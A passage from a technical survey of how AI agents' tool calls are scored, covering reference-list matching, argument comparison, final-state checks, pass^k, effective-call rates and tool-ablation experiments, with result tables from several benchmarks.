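which is half the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 0.67 gains from any extra call that has more than a one-in-three chance of matching. At an F1 of 0.2, a one-in-ten chance is enough to break even. F1 therefore rewards guessing most when the agent is doing badly.

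Some benchmarks don't penalise extra calls in their main result. A conversation passes T1-Bench if the agent reproduces every reference call with its parameters and outputs. The pass rule sets no minimum for precision, so an agent could make dozens of other calls and still pass.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found large differences in how many tool calls models made on *M³-Bench*, a test of agents that work with images and text. The reference runs average 6.3 calls per task. The table shows three of the models, with F1 calculated from the published precision and recall. A panel of language models judged task completion.

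| Model | Calls per task | Precision | Recall | F1 | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.7 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 14.8 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Of all the models tested, Haiku had the highest precision, Gemini the highest F1 and GPT-5 the highest recall. GPT-5 also had the highest task completion, although about eleven of its fifteen calls per task matched nothing in the reference. Some of those calls were probably wasted, but others may have been retries or steps on a route that the reference doesn't contain. A language model built the reference by deleting the failed and redundant calls from an earlier run, and people then checked the result. This makes low precision especially likely, particularly for an agent that explores before it acts.

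"Precision" has more than one meaning. *UniToolCall* fills in missed calls with blanks before calculating it, so an agent that makes one correct call when three were expected gets a precision of 1/3, whereas the ordinary formula gives 1.

### Matching arguments

Calling the right tool with the wrong arguments is often useless, so many scores compare arguments as well as tool names. MultiCAT-Bench, which Lassiter and Bent summarise, has ten measures. One is accuracy, the share of responses that are entirely correct. The other nine are precision, recall and F1, each computed for tool names, arguments and fully correct calls.

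Scoring tool names and arguments separately helps a developer see whether an agent picks the wrong tools or fills in their arguments badly. But the argument scores cover only calls whose tool name was correct, so an agent that finds one right tool in ten and fills in its arguments perfectly gets full marks for arguments on that task. The formula for tool-name precision in Lassiter and Bent's survey counts fully correct calls instead of correct names, so anyone who implements it as written will get the same value as overall precision.

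Comparing arguments as text rejects many good calls. Suppose the reference for the receipts task specifies the sum 18.00 + 42.50 + 45.00. The agent entered 18.00 + 42.50 + 50.00 × 0.90, which has the same value. A strict text comparison rejects the call, and the run's precision and recall both fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

Syntax-tree matching removes some of these false rejections. Patil, Mao and colleagues introduced it for function calls in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). A program first parses the call into its parts, as a compiler does with a line of code: the function's name, each parameter and each value. It then compares the parts one by one. The following two calls differ as text but match as trees, because the order of named parameters and the trailing zeros make no difference:

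`convert_currency(amount=50.00, from="USD", to="EUR")`

`convert_currency(to="EUR", from="USD", amount=50)`

The evaluator can also list several accepted values for a parameter, such as "USD" and "US dollar". The program doesn't have to run the functions, so it can easily cover thousands of them. But it can't detect when two different inputs would produce the same result. If the calculator takes its sum as text, the tree stores the whole sum as a single value, and the agent's call still fails unless the evaluator listed the agent's version of the sum.

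Free text, such as a search query, is harder to match. *m&amp;m's* (2024), an earlier benchmark of multi-step tool use, reports its score for argument values in an appendix and warns that superficial differences in wording distort it. UniToolCall accepts a call that doesn't match exactly if its wording overlaps enough with the reference (a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7). This allows for paraphrases but can also accept errors. The queries "dollar to euro exchange rate on 3 May" and "dollar to euro exchange rate on 5 May" share seven of their eight words in order, so they would score 0.875 even though one has the wrong date.

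Scoring also needs a rule for retries. Agents often get an error, correct the input and call the tool again, and a step-by-step comparison counts the failed attempt against them. Yu and colleagues compare only the agent's last call to the tool at each step of the reference. This suits tools that do nothing when they fail, but not a tool that sends money, where the first attempt matters as much as the last.

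Finally, the program needs a rule for pairing the agent's calls with the reference calls. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditKIT, a library of scoring methods, and reports that several existing tools, including BFCL, pair calls first-come, first-served. Suppose the reference list contains two searches. The first can be for either the dollar rate or the pound rate, and the second must be for the dollar rate. An agent searches for the dollar rate and then the pound rate. A first-come program pairs the dollar search with the first reference call, which leaves the pound search paired with the second, where it doesn't fit, so the program counts one match. AuditKIT uses the pairing that gives the most matches, so it counts two.

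Arora and colleagues used AuditKIT to compare the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 100 questions from each of five BFCL categories. The two models scored almost the same in the four categories that require calls. On questions that need several calls to different tools, the smaller model led on F1 (0.905 to 0.897) and the larger one on exact matches (0.81 to 0.80), but both gaps are far too small to be meaningful. A test made up only of questions that need a tool would have missed the largest difference, which came on questions that none of the tools could answer. On those, the larger model correctly made no call 71% of the time and the smaller one 59%, though even here the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

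### Matching the list and getting the answer right

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared list-matching scores with the correctness of final answers. The benchmark has 5,670 queries and 1,228 working tools from ten fields, including travel, finance and music. Some queries need several independent calls, and others need a chain in which each call uses the output of the one before. A language model proposed the sets of independent calls, while people designed the chains and a model filled in the details. Each set of independent calls comes with a simple query that states what the user wants (such as sorting hotels by review score) and a hard query that only implies it (such as asking for "hotels with good record").

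Exact match in TRAJECT-Bench compares tool names but not arguments, which have a separate score. Inclusion, or recall, is the share of expected tools that the agent called. A language model judged whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the results for four models on queries with independent calls.

| Model | Simple: exact match | Simple: correct answers | Hard: exact match | Hard: inclusion | Hard: correct answers |
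|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.517 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 0.851 | 0.911 | 0.442 | 0.652 | 0.498 |
| GPT5-mini | 0.817 | 0.834 | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.380 |
| Claude-3.7 | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.135 | 0.554 | 0.246 |

These models date from 2025 and current ones would probably score higher, but the differences between the columns matter more here than the scores themselves. On hard queries, GPT5-mini answered 38.0% correctly but matched the expected tools on only 15.5%, so it reached a correct answer with a different set of tools on at least 22.5% of the queries. GPT5-mini is close to Claude-3.7 on exact match, but its answer accuracy is about halfway between that of Claude-3.7 and Claude-4.

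The gap has several possible causes. A single unnecessary call prevents an exact match, and He and colleagues saw many such calls. One agent, for example, fetched every airport code in the world to answer a question about Zurich. A model may also have answered from its training data, or the judge may have accepted a wrong answer. The scores alone don't separate these cases.

He and colleagues also had a language model rate how well each series of calls could solve the query, as a substitute for exact match on tasks with no reference list. The ratings rose and fell with exact match, and they conclude that the judge is an effective substitute. But the judge may also have the same weakness as exact match. On hard queries, GPT5-mini's average rating was about a third of Claude-4's (1.7 versus 4.9), although GPT5-mini gave nearly three quarters as many correct answers.

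The score also depends on which tools the harness offers. Claude-4's exact match on hard queries fell from 0.445 to about 0.03 when it had to choose from 20 tools picked by a retrieval program instead of all the tools in the relevant field. The retrieval program had left out more than 40% of the tools the agent needed, so the 0.03 on its own understates how well the model chooses tools.

GeoAgentBench shows the opposite error, in which the calls match well but the result is bad. Yu and colleagues had a Gemini model plan all its calls in advance, with no chance to revise the plan if something went wrong. Its F1 over tool names was 85%, the highest of any agent in the study, but its finished maps scored an average of 3.7 out of 100 when a vision model compared them with the reference maps. When the same model could respond to each result, its F1 was 82% and its maps scored 66. Comparing tool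 names can't detect a wrong file path or coordinate system, either of which can ruin a map.

### When several routes are valid

The main objection to reference lists is that they penalise valid routes the evaluator didn't list. The receipts agent, for instance, reached the right total but lost a third of its marks.

One way to reduce the problem is to design tasks with a single sensible route. For TRAJECT-Bench, He and colleagues kept only one of each set of tools that did the same job, such as flight-search services. This makes the scoring fairer but the test less realistic, since agents in use often have to choose between overlapping tools. Some of that difficulty remains because the benchmark includes related tools with different purposes. For instance, models confused searching Spotify with searching YouTube Music.

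Another solution is to list several acceptable routes. AuditKIT lets the evaluator do this under the label "any_of" and scores each run against the route it fits best. If the receipts reference included the route with `search`, the run would score 1 under every rule that compares names. Arora and colleagues describe the result as optimistic, because the program chooses the route after the run, based on what the agent did. A longer list makes it more likely that a poor run resembles one of the routes, so scores from tasks with many listed routes aren't directly comparable with scores from tasks with one. The lists can also become long, because AuditKIT treats each alternative as a complete route. A task with three steps and two acceptable tools at each step needs eight routes. With a decision tree, the evaluator doesn't have to write out every route in full. Multi-Mission Tool Bench, a benchmark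 that *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes, uses one to score both whether the agent took an optimal path and how far it got.

Allowing any order helps when the steps don't depend on each other, but not when the agent chooses a different tool. It also excuses real mistakes, such as adding up the receipts before converting the dollars. As a compromise, AuditKIT has the evaluator group the calls that can happen together. A reference written as [[a, b], [c]] means the agent can make calls a and b at the same time but needs their results for c. The program can then distinguish an agent that made independent calls one by one, which is only slow, from one that made a dependent call before its input existed.

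An evaluator can also list the evidence a task requires instead of the calls, as *Beyond Task Success* (2026) does with its evidence graphs.

### Checking only the final state

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of multiple routes by not scoring the route. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer, played by a language model, and uses tools to read and change a database. It must also follow a written policy, for instance on which tickets a passenger can cancel.

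For each task, the designers list the database changes that a correct run makes and any facts that the customer must receive. A run passes if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain those facts. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but can make only the return or the exchange and wants to know how much each would save. The agent has to record the return correctly and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look up orders and products any number of times, in any sequence.

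The method requires each task to have a single correct end state, which takes work to ensure. If the instructions don't specify how the customer wants to pay, for example, two equally good runs can end with different databases. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until they found no such ambiguity, and ran every shop task more than 40 times to look for faults. Later audits still found faults in τ-bench, as well as in BFCL.

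Newer benchmarks still use the method. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in software products, passes a run only if its changes to the database exactly match the expected ones, and gives no partial credit. It counts tool calls separately to measure how much work a run takes. Anthropic's engineers recommend partial credit for tasks with several parts, since an agent that identifies a customer's problem but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

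A final-state check can't detect a breach of procedure that leaves the database unchanged. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm it. Cao and colleagues counted hidden breaches in runs that τ-bench scored as successes, and their findings suggest that the problem is common.

A pass also may not be good evidence that the agent followed the policy document. When Yao and colleagues took the document away from GPT-4o, its pass rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its passes there evidently required no more than common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so a pass on these tasks is better evidence that the agent applied the policy.

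A failed check doesn't show what went wrong either. To find out, Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o runs from the shop tasks. Four failed because of errors in the task. Of the other 36, about 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information for the customer, 25% a wrong decision about what to do, and 19% a request that the agent only partly resolved. Comparing the agent's calls with a reference list could have flagged many of the wrong arguments automatically.

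### Passing every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent passes the same task in all of k separate trials. The older measure pass@k is the probability that it passes at least one of them. If the agent passes c out of n trials, the estimate for one task is:

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c passes) / (ways to choose k of the n trials)

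The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent passes three of the four trials on one task. There are six ways to choose two of the four trials, and in three of them both are passes, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.50. Squaring the pass rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, but that method overestimates on average when there are few trials.

Pass^k can distinguish agents with the same average pass rate. One agent might always pass half the tasks and never pass the others, while another has a 50% chance of passing each task. Both have a pass^1 of 0.50, but pass^8 is still 0.50 for the first agent and about 0.004 for the second. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it passes, but couldn't rely on the second for any task.

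GPT-4o passed about 61% of individual trials on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks reliably and others erratically. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect the same service each time, and pass@k for uses where one success out of several attempts is enough. Both measures can be used with any criterion for passing a run. If the criterion is an exact match with a list of calls, pass^k measures how consistently the agent follows that list.

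### When a call is mandatory

Anthropic's January 2026 guidance advises against checking for a fixed sequence of calls, but its sample test for a refund agent requires `verify_identity`, `process_refund` with an amount of no more than 100, and `send_confirmation`. The test also checks the final state, and the guidance notes that the example is meant to illustrate the range of possible checks. The test is compatible with the advice because a list of required calls leaves the agent free to make others in between, while a fixed sequence does not.

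Mullen and Gunderman (2026), developers at Google, give similar advice in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They recommend a strict check for a particular call when a task is simple and has one best solution. For complex tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but correct path, they advise against enforcing a sequence and suggest judging whether the agent solved the problem safely. In their example of a strict check, an agent asked about the weather in Mountain View, California, fails if it doesn't search the web. An agent that guessed "sunny" from memory might well be right, but its users couldn't rely on it.

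The case for checking an agent's calls is strongest when a step protects someone but doesn't change the final result. If an agent refunds a customer without verifying their identity, and the customer turns out to be genuine, the database will be correct. The agent would have refunded an impostor too, but only the trace shows that it skipped the check.

Galtea recommends its all-or-nothing rule for processes governed by safety or policy, where calling an unexpected tool should fail the run. But the rule ignores order, so an agent that verified the customer's identity after paying the refund would pass. The rule would also fail an agent for a harmless extra look at the order history. A more precise test would require `verify_identity` to come before `process_refund`, forbid the tools that could do damage and allow everything else.

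A required call also doesn't guarantee that the agent used the result. An agent can pass the weather test by searching the web and then ignoring what it finds, so the test needs to check the answer too. And testing only for required calls encourages agents to make those calls all the time. Anthropic's team ran into this problem when testing web search in Claude, and included both queries that need a search, such as the weather, and queries that don't, such as who founded Apple. Even with both kinds, the team had to revise the instructions and the tests many times to stop the model from searching too much or too little.

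## Scores that credit calls for what they contributed

An evaluator can score an agent by the share of its calls that contributed to the task, instead of checking its calls against a reference list. This score resembles precision, but a call counts as useful because of the information it returns, regardless of which tool the agent used. The difficulty is deciding which calls were useful.

### How TAE-Bench labels calls

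*Beyond Task Success* introduced TAE-Bench in November 2026, a set of 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In 148 "routine" tasks, the agent follows stated rules, for example by applying a reimbursement policy to receipts. In the other 43 "strategy" tasks, it has to work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. The designers tested 27 models in the same harness with the same 27 tools, so the scores don't reflect differences between harnesses.

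Three people first solved each task independently. The designers pooled the facts that these solutions relied on, traced each one to its source and added anything else that the answer depended on. They arranged all of this in an evidence graph, which links each fact, rule, intermediate result and final state to the items it supports. The graphs contain 11,846 items, about 62 per task.

Each item has a check that a program can run on the trace. In one expenses task, a receipt and the company's rule on alcohol together support the conclusion that a claim is for alcohol. An agent can pass the receipt check by extracting the receipt's text or looking at the image, so the graph doesn't require a particular tool.

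The program goes through the calls in order, leaving out the final submission, and gives each one a label:

- **Error:** the call failed.
- **Repeat:** the agent had already made the same call successfully, with the same arguments.
- **Effective:** the call satisfied a check that no earlier call had satisfied, or it prepared the way for a call that did.
- **Redundant:** the call worked but did neither.

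A preparatory call gets credit only if it contributes to a later call that satisfies a check. Suppose an agent writes a script, runs it and opens the output file, where the required total first appears. Only the last call satisfies a check, but the scoring program traces the file back to the script and credits all three calls. If the agent never ran the script, writing it would get no credit.

The effective interaction rate (EIR) of a run is:

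EIR = effective calls / all calls except the submission

A model's EIR is the share of its calls that were effective, averaged over the tasks it solved. In the designers' main example, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved the same task with two effective calls each. Sol made three calls in total and DeepSeek made fifteen, so their EIRs were 0.67 and 0.13. The difference here comes entirely from the total number of calls. Labelling calls as effective adds more information when agents differ in how many effective calls they make.

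In the receipts example, the search would earn credit because it returned the exchange rate the agent needed. All three calls would be effective, giving the run an EIR of 1, compared with a precision of 0.67. This assumes the check accepts a rate of €0.90. If it required the official rate on the date of the receipt, a search that returned a different rate would be redundant. The evaluator therefore still has to decide which facts the check should accept, even though they no longer have to decide which tool was best.

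### What the models scored

The table shows eight of the 27 models. The numbers of calls include failed runs.

| Model | Routine: solved | Routine: EIR | Routine: calls | Strategy: solved | Strategy: EIR | Strategy: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 81.8% | 14.7 | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 79.9% | 14.9 | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 93.2% | 72.1% | 18.6 | 60.5% | 50.2% | 24.8 |
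| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.5% | 50.7% | 32.9 | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 17.8 | 60.5% | 46.2% | 34.2 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 83.8% | 66.1% | 21.1 | 39.5% | 54.9% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.1% | 37.1% | 50.8 | 41.9% | 22.3% | 92.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66.9% | 74.1% | 15.7 | 41.9% | 54.6% | 22.6 |

Every model had a lower solve rate and a lower EIR on the strategy tasks than on the routine ones. Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro tied for the most strategy tasks solved, but Kimi made more than twice as many calls and had a much lower EIR.

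### Whether people would agree with the labels

The designers plan to test the labels against human judgement by having two reviewers label every call in a sample of runs without seeing the program's labels. They would accept a miss rate of up to 10%, meaning that the program could fail to credit up to a tenth of the calls that people consider useful. They set no limit on how often it may credit calls that people consider useless. *Beyond Task Success* reports no results from this comparison. The designers did confirm that each graph recognises the necessary calls in their own reference solution, but a reference solution is the easiest kind of route to recognise.

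The ranking could change if the program missed useful calls mostly from one model, whereas equal misses across all models would only lower every score. For example, if 80% of each model's calls were useful, and the program missed a tenth of one model's useful calls and none of another's, it would report 72% and 80%. That gap is about as large as the one between Terra and Astra on the tasks both solved.

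The program may miss more preparatory work by models that write a lot of code, because it can follow only certain patterns in code when it traces a result back to earlier calls. On 48 tasks that all the GPT and Claude models solved, the share of calls that used code was 14.5 percentage points lower for the GPT models than for the Claude models.

Calls labeled "redundant" account for most of the difference in call counts in two model comparisons, and that label is the one most open to dispute. MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.6 fewer calls per task than MiMo-V2.6-Flash on the tasks both solved. Redundant calls accounted for 82% of the difference, and repeats and errors for only 8%. Between Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan hy4, redundant calls accounted for 84%, and repeats and errors for 1%. Anyone can verify that a call failed or repeated an earlier one, but the "redundant" label is correct only if the graph's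 items and checks cover everything useful the call could have returned.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Because EIR covers only successful runs, a model can raise its average by failing hard tasks. Suppose one model solves an easy task with an EIR of 0.80 and a hard one with 0.40, while another solves only the easy task, with 0.70. The second model averages 0.70 and the first 0.60, although the first scored higher on the task they both solved.

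This may be why Sonnet 5.5 has a higher EIR than Opus 5.5 on strategy tasks. Sonnet's average covers the 18 strategy tasks it solved, and Opus's covers 26. On the 91 tasks that Sonnet, Opus and Claude Haiku 5.5 all solved, Opus was slightly ahead (76.5% to 75.3%). But only eight of those were strategy tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which model is more efficient on strategy tasks.

The designers therefore also compare pairs of models on the tasks both solved:

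| Models compared | Tasks both solved | Calls per task | Difference in EIR (first minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra | 158 | 15.2 and 18.9 | +8.2 points |
| Gemini-4-Argon and Gemini-3.8-Flash | 105 | 16.4 and 36.0 | +28.9 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Kimi-K3 | 127 | 27.0 and 29.7 | −2.6 points |

The newer Kimi model made fewer calls but had a slightly lower EIR, so neither measure can replace the other. More often, the model that makes fewer calls also has the higher EIR. The designers compared 22 pairs of models from the same company that differed in accuracy by at least five points. The more accurate model had the higher EIR in 19 pairs and made fewer calls in 19. This is some evidence that EIR measures something related to ability, though the pairs overlap and so aren't 22 independent tests.

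Pairwise comparison is fairer, but it drops a lot of data. Only 18 tasks were solved by all 27 models, so a fair comparison of them all would rest on less than a tenth of the benchmark. Pairwise comparison also ignores failed runs, where agents often waste the most. Kimi-K3 failed 31% of the tasks, but those runs used 77% of its tokens (the units of text a model processes). A developer trying to cut costs would want to look at those runs first.

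### What counts as one call

An agent can do the same work in one large call or many small ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra encoded a problem, solved it and saved the result in a single Python call. Kimi-K3.1-Pro spread the work over eight calls, with extra checks, and also got the right answer.

Splitting useful work into smaller calls raises EIR if the agent also makes some useless calls. Suppose two agents each have to read 32 receipts. The first combines them into large images and reads them in four effective calls, while the second reads them one at a time in 32. Each also makes ten redundant calls. The first agent has an EIR of 4/14, or 0.29, and the second has 32/42, or 0.76, even though the first did the same work with a third as many calls.

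The example is close to a real task that four models completed successfully. GPT-6.1 Sol combined 32 receipts into four sheets and finished in 14 calls. GPT-6.1 Terra extracted the text of each receipt separately and made 50 calls in all. Kimi-K3.1-Pro made 73 calls and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 85.

Fewer calls don't always mean lower costs either. A model can request several calls at once and read all the results together. Terra made its 32 text-extraction calls in two such rounds and needed nine rounds for the whole task, compared with Sol's twelve. On routine tasks, Terra made more calls than Astra on average but used about a third fewer tokens (224,000 versus 331,000). The number of rounds also predicts token use better than the number of calls does. For the typical model, rounds accounted for about 94% of the variation in tokens between tasks, and calls for 79%. Both figures were calculated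 on a logarithmic scale, using tasks left out when fitting the prediction. Rounds or tokens are therefore better units than calls for measuring cost.

### Useful calls that earn nothing

No graph can list everything that might help to solve a task. In one strategy task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to identify the structure of a mesh from a picture. It built three candidate meshes, projected each onto the picture and measured the error. One was off by a median of 2 pixels and the other two by about 13, and the agent gave the correct answer after 35 calls. *Beyond Task Success* presents this as well-organised tool use, yet only eight of the calls counted as effective, for an EIR of 0.23. Some of the other 27 may have been wasted, but others may have helped to rule out wrong answers.

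Double-checking also lowers the score. A call that finds a known fact again in another way earns no new credit, so an agent that confirmed the exchange rate with a second source would drop from 3/3 to 3/4. Sahoo and colleagues treat skipped verification as a sign of a lucky success, so the same check could raise the agent's score under their method.

The rule for repeats is stricter. If an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again to check the edit, the second reading counts as a repeat because the tool and the arguments are the same. The content has changed, but the program doesn't check repeated calls for new evidence.

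The opposite error is to credit a call whose result the agent ignored. The older Kimi-K3 failed the mesh task after finding evidence against its answer. Its chosen structure implied 2,002 shortest paths between two points, but its analysis of the picture had found one. In another task, Qwen3.8-Max printed a list that showed an empty formula cell and then submitted the spreadsheet unchanged. EIR excludes these runs if they fail, but an agent can also find a fact, ignore it and answer correctly from memory. The call still counts as effective because the check only shows that the fact appeared in the trace.

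### Three other measures

The execution success rate is the share of calls that name an existing tool and run without an error. It needs no graph or answer key. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) applied it to three open models on 300 web tasks, using twelve combinations of agent-building software and communication protocol. Only Qwen2.5-7B recorded any tool calls, so the other two models have no rate.

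For Qwen2.5-7B, the three combinations with the highest execution success rates (0.67 to 0.68) had the three lowest task-completion scores (0.51 to 0.54). The combination with the best completion score, 0.80, had an execution success rate of 0.64. A high execution success rate mainly shows that the agent can fill in the inputs. The completion scores are also doubtful because a language model produced them. Mistral-7B received completion scores as high as 0.68 with no recorded calls, on a benchmark with tasks such as adding towels to an online shopping cart.

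Tool Instrumental Utility (TIU) also takes into account whether tool use goes together with success. Bajpai, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Waking Up Blind*, proposed it for agents that answer questions about images:

TIU = reliability × (1 + correlation) / 2 × tanh(selectivity)

Reliability is the execution success rate. The correlation between using a tool and answering correctly is averaged over the tools. Selectivity measures how far the agent's choices depart from using all tools equally often, and tanh keeps that factor below 1.

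Bajpai and colleagues compared a baseline agent with one they had trained. Average TIU rose from 0.36 to 0.45, but the correlation stayed close to zero (−0.003 and 0.009). The improvement came almost entirely from fewer failed calls and a stronger preference for certain tools. On one set of questions, TIU fell from 0.40 to 0.38 while accuracy rose from 74.6% to 79.6%.

Rewarding selectivity is questionable, because an agent that calls the same tool for every image is highly selective whether or not the tool suits the question. Several of the published values are also puzzling because they are around 3. Under the stated formula, an agent with four tools can't score above the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39 (or 2 with base-2 logarithms).

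Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because agents may use tools mainly on difficult questions. Suppose a tool raises an agent's success on hard questions from 20% to 50%, and the agent answers 90% of easy questions correctly without the tool. If the agent uses the tool only on hard questions, tool use will correlate with failure even though the tool helps.

The cost gap is the difference between what the agent spent and the cost of the cheapest route that would have worked. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave every tool in a set of travel-planning tasks a price and used a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the cheapest sequence. In the paper's example, the agent made three calls costing 22.22, 38.55 and 23.56, a total of 84.33. The cheapest route had two calls costing 40.73 and 42.67, a total of 83.40, so the gap was 0.93.

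Some tools combine several steps, but each costs as much as the separate steps together, give or take a small random amount. An agent therefore can't reduce its expected cost just by making fewer, larger calls.

The gap also shows how much a departure from the best route matters. Qwen3-8B found the cheapest route in only 17% of the five-step tasks, but its average gap was just 0.48 on a total cost of roughly 100. GPT-5 found the cheapest route 96% of the time, with an average gap of 0.06. Like EIR, the gap covers only runs that reach the goal. It also requires the evaluator to know every possible route and its price, which is realistic in an artificial environment but rarely outside one.

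### The call that was never made

Like precision, EIR can rise when an agent leaves out the calls it is unsure about. The receipts agent that read the file and did the rest from memory made one effective call, so its EIR is 1, the same as that of the agent that looked up the rate and used the calculator. An agent that makes no calls has no EIR, even if it should have made several.

The Tool Dexterity Index divides by opportunities, so its score counts missed calls, but someone has to decide where the opportunities were. CostBench avoids this problem by making every step compulsory. Each tool needs the output of an earlier one, so an agent can't skip a step and guess.

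Reporting accuracy next to EIR helps reveal wrong guesses. An agent that relies on memory and gets six of ten such tasks right has an accuracy of 60% but an EIR of 1, because the four failures drop out of the average. An agent that solves all ten and makes one redundant call for every three effective ones has an accuracy of 100% and an EIR of 0.75.

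## Experiments that remove or force the tool

An evaluator can test whether a missing call mattered by rerunning the same item and forcing the agent to call the tool, and can test whether a call was wasted by rerunning the item without the tool. These experiments measure how the tool affects a particular model's performance, instead of relying on an expert's opinion about optimal use.

The full design runs each item three times: without the tool, with a forced call, and with the model free to choose. Comparing the no-tool and forced runs shows how much the tool helps on that item. The free-choice run shows whether the model called the tool on the items where it helps.

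### Need, utility and affordability

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, used this design to test seven models with a web search tool and a calculator. In their terms, a model has a true need for the tool on an item if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. The true utility of the tool is the change in the score:

true utility = score with a forced call − score without the tool

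Under affordability, a call that costs money is worth making only when its expected gain exceeds its cost, and a budget of K calls should go to the K items with the largest gains.

Suppose a model has to answer the receipts question without `convert_currency`. If it uses a rate of €0.90 from memory, it gets the right total of €105.50, so it doesn't need the converter and the utility is 0. If it uses €1.10, it gets the wrong total, €115.50, and needs the converter. The utility is then 1 if the forced call leads to the right total. Whether the call is needed depends on the model, which a single list of expected calls can't express.

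Utility can be positive only when the no-tool score is below perfect, because a tool can't improve a perfect answer. Even when a model needs a tool, it may gain nothing from it if the search finds nothing useful or the model misreads the result.

Web search often improved the results but also often made them worse when Wu and colleagues asked models to write a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other things that users had mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o checked the claims in each paragraph by searching the web, and the score was the share that were correct. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored below 0.9 on 350 items, which the study counted as needing search. Forcing it to search moved 154 of these (44%) into a higher score band. On the other 150, where it already did well, searching moved 48 (32%) into a lower band. Asked about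 "Sky Blue" without search, for example, the model described the colour and made no mistakes. After a search that returned pages about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, it wrote about the club and scored 0.58.

### How well seven models chose

The table gives the results on the same 500 items. Brackets show the share of items on which the model called the tool. The column for random calls is calculated from the published figures as the no-tool score plus the model's own call rate times the average gain from a forced call.

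| Model | No tool | Forced call | Own choice | Same call rate, at random | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |
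| Gemma3-27B-IT | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |

The hindsight optimum calls the tool on exactly the items where the forced run scored higher than the no-tool run. Llama and Mistral both scored 0.70 when free to choose, but Llama searched every time and Mistral never did. An outcome score alone would rate them equal, although Mistral would have scored 0.13 higher if it had always searched.

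GPT-5.5 called the tool on 32% of the items, close to the optimum of 39%, but it called on the wrong items. It scored 0.85, which is no better than without the tool and the same as random calling would produce. Optimal calling would have scored 0.94. With the same number of calls, all on items that benefited, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 0.92. An evaluator who looked only at how often it called might therefore wrongly conclude that it judged well when it needed the tool.

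GPT-OSS-120B searched about as often but chose better when to do it. It got nearly three quarters of the benefit of always searching (0.11 out of 0.15) with less than a third of the calls. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Perplexity as the search engine, searching improved the result on 173 items, and the model chose to search on only 79 of them. It also searched on 65 items where searching made no difference or made the result worse.

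Models made worse choices when they had a budget. The researchers gave them an imaginary $10,000 for the 500 questions and varied the price of a call. Most models called less as the price rose, but they regularly overspent even when the instructions stated how many calls they had left. When a model had to work out that number itself, it failed to keep to the budget. A score with a fixed penalty for each missed call is a poor measure of this kind of failure, because missing a call that would have gained 0.8 loses far more than missing one that would have gained 0.05.

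### Why the hindsight optimum is too high

Wu and colleagues describe their optimum as an upper bound because it uses the better of the two results, with and without the tool. Some of those better results are due to luck. If a tool has no effect and a model answers each question correctly in 85% of runs, a run with the tool and a run without it will both be wrong about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). The hindsight optimum would then be 0.98, although no policy for calling the tool could do better than 0.85. Real tests contain some questions that a model always gets right and others that it always gets wrong, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

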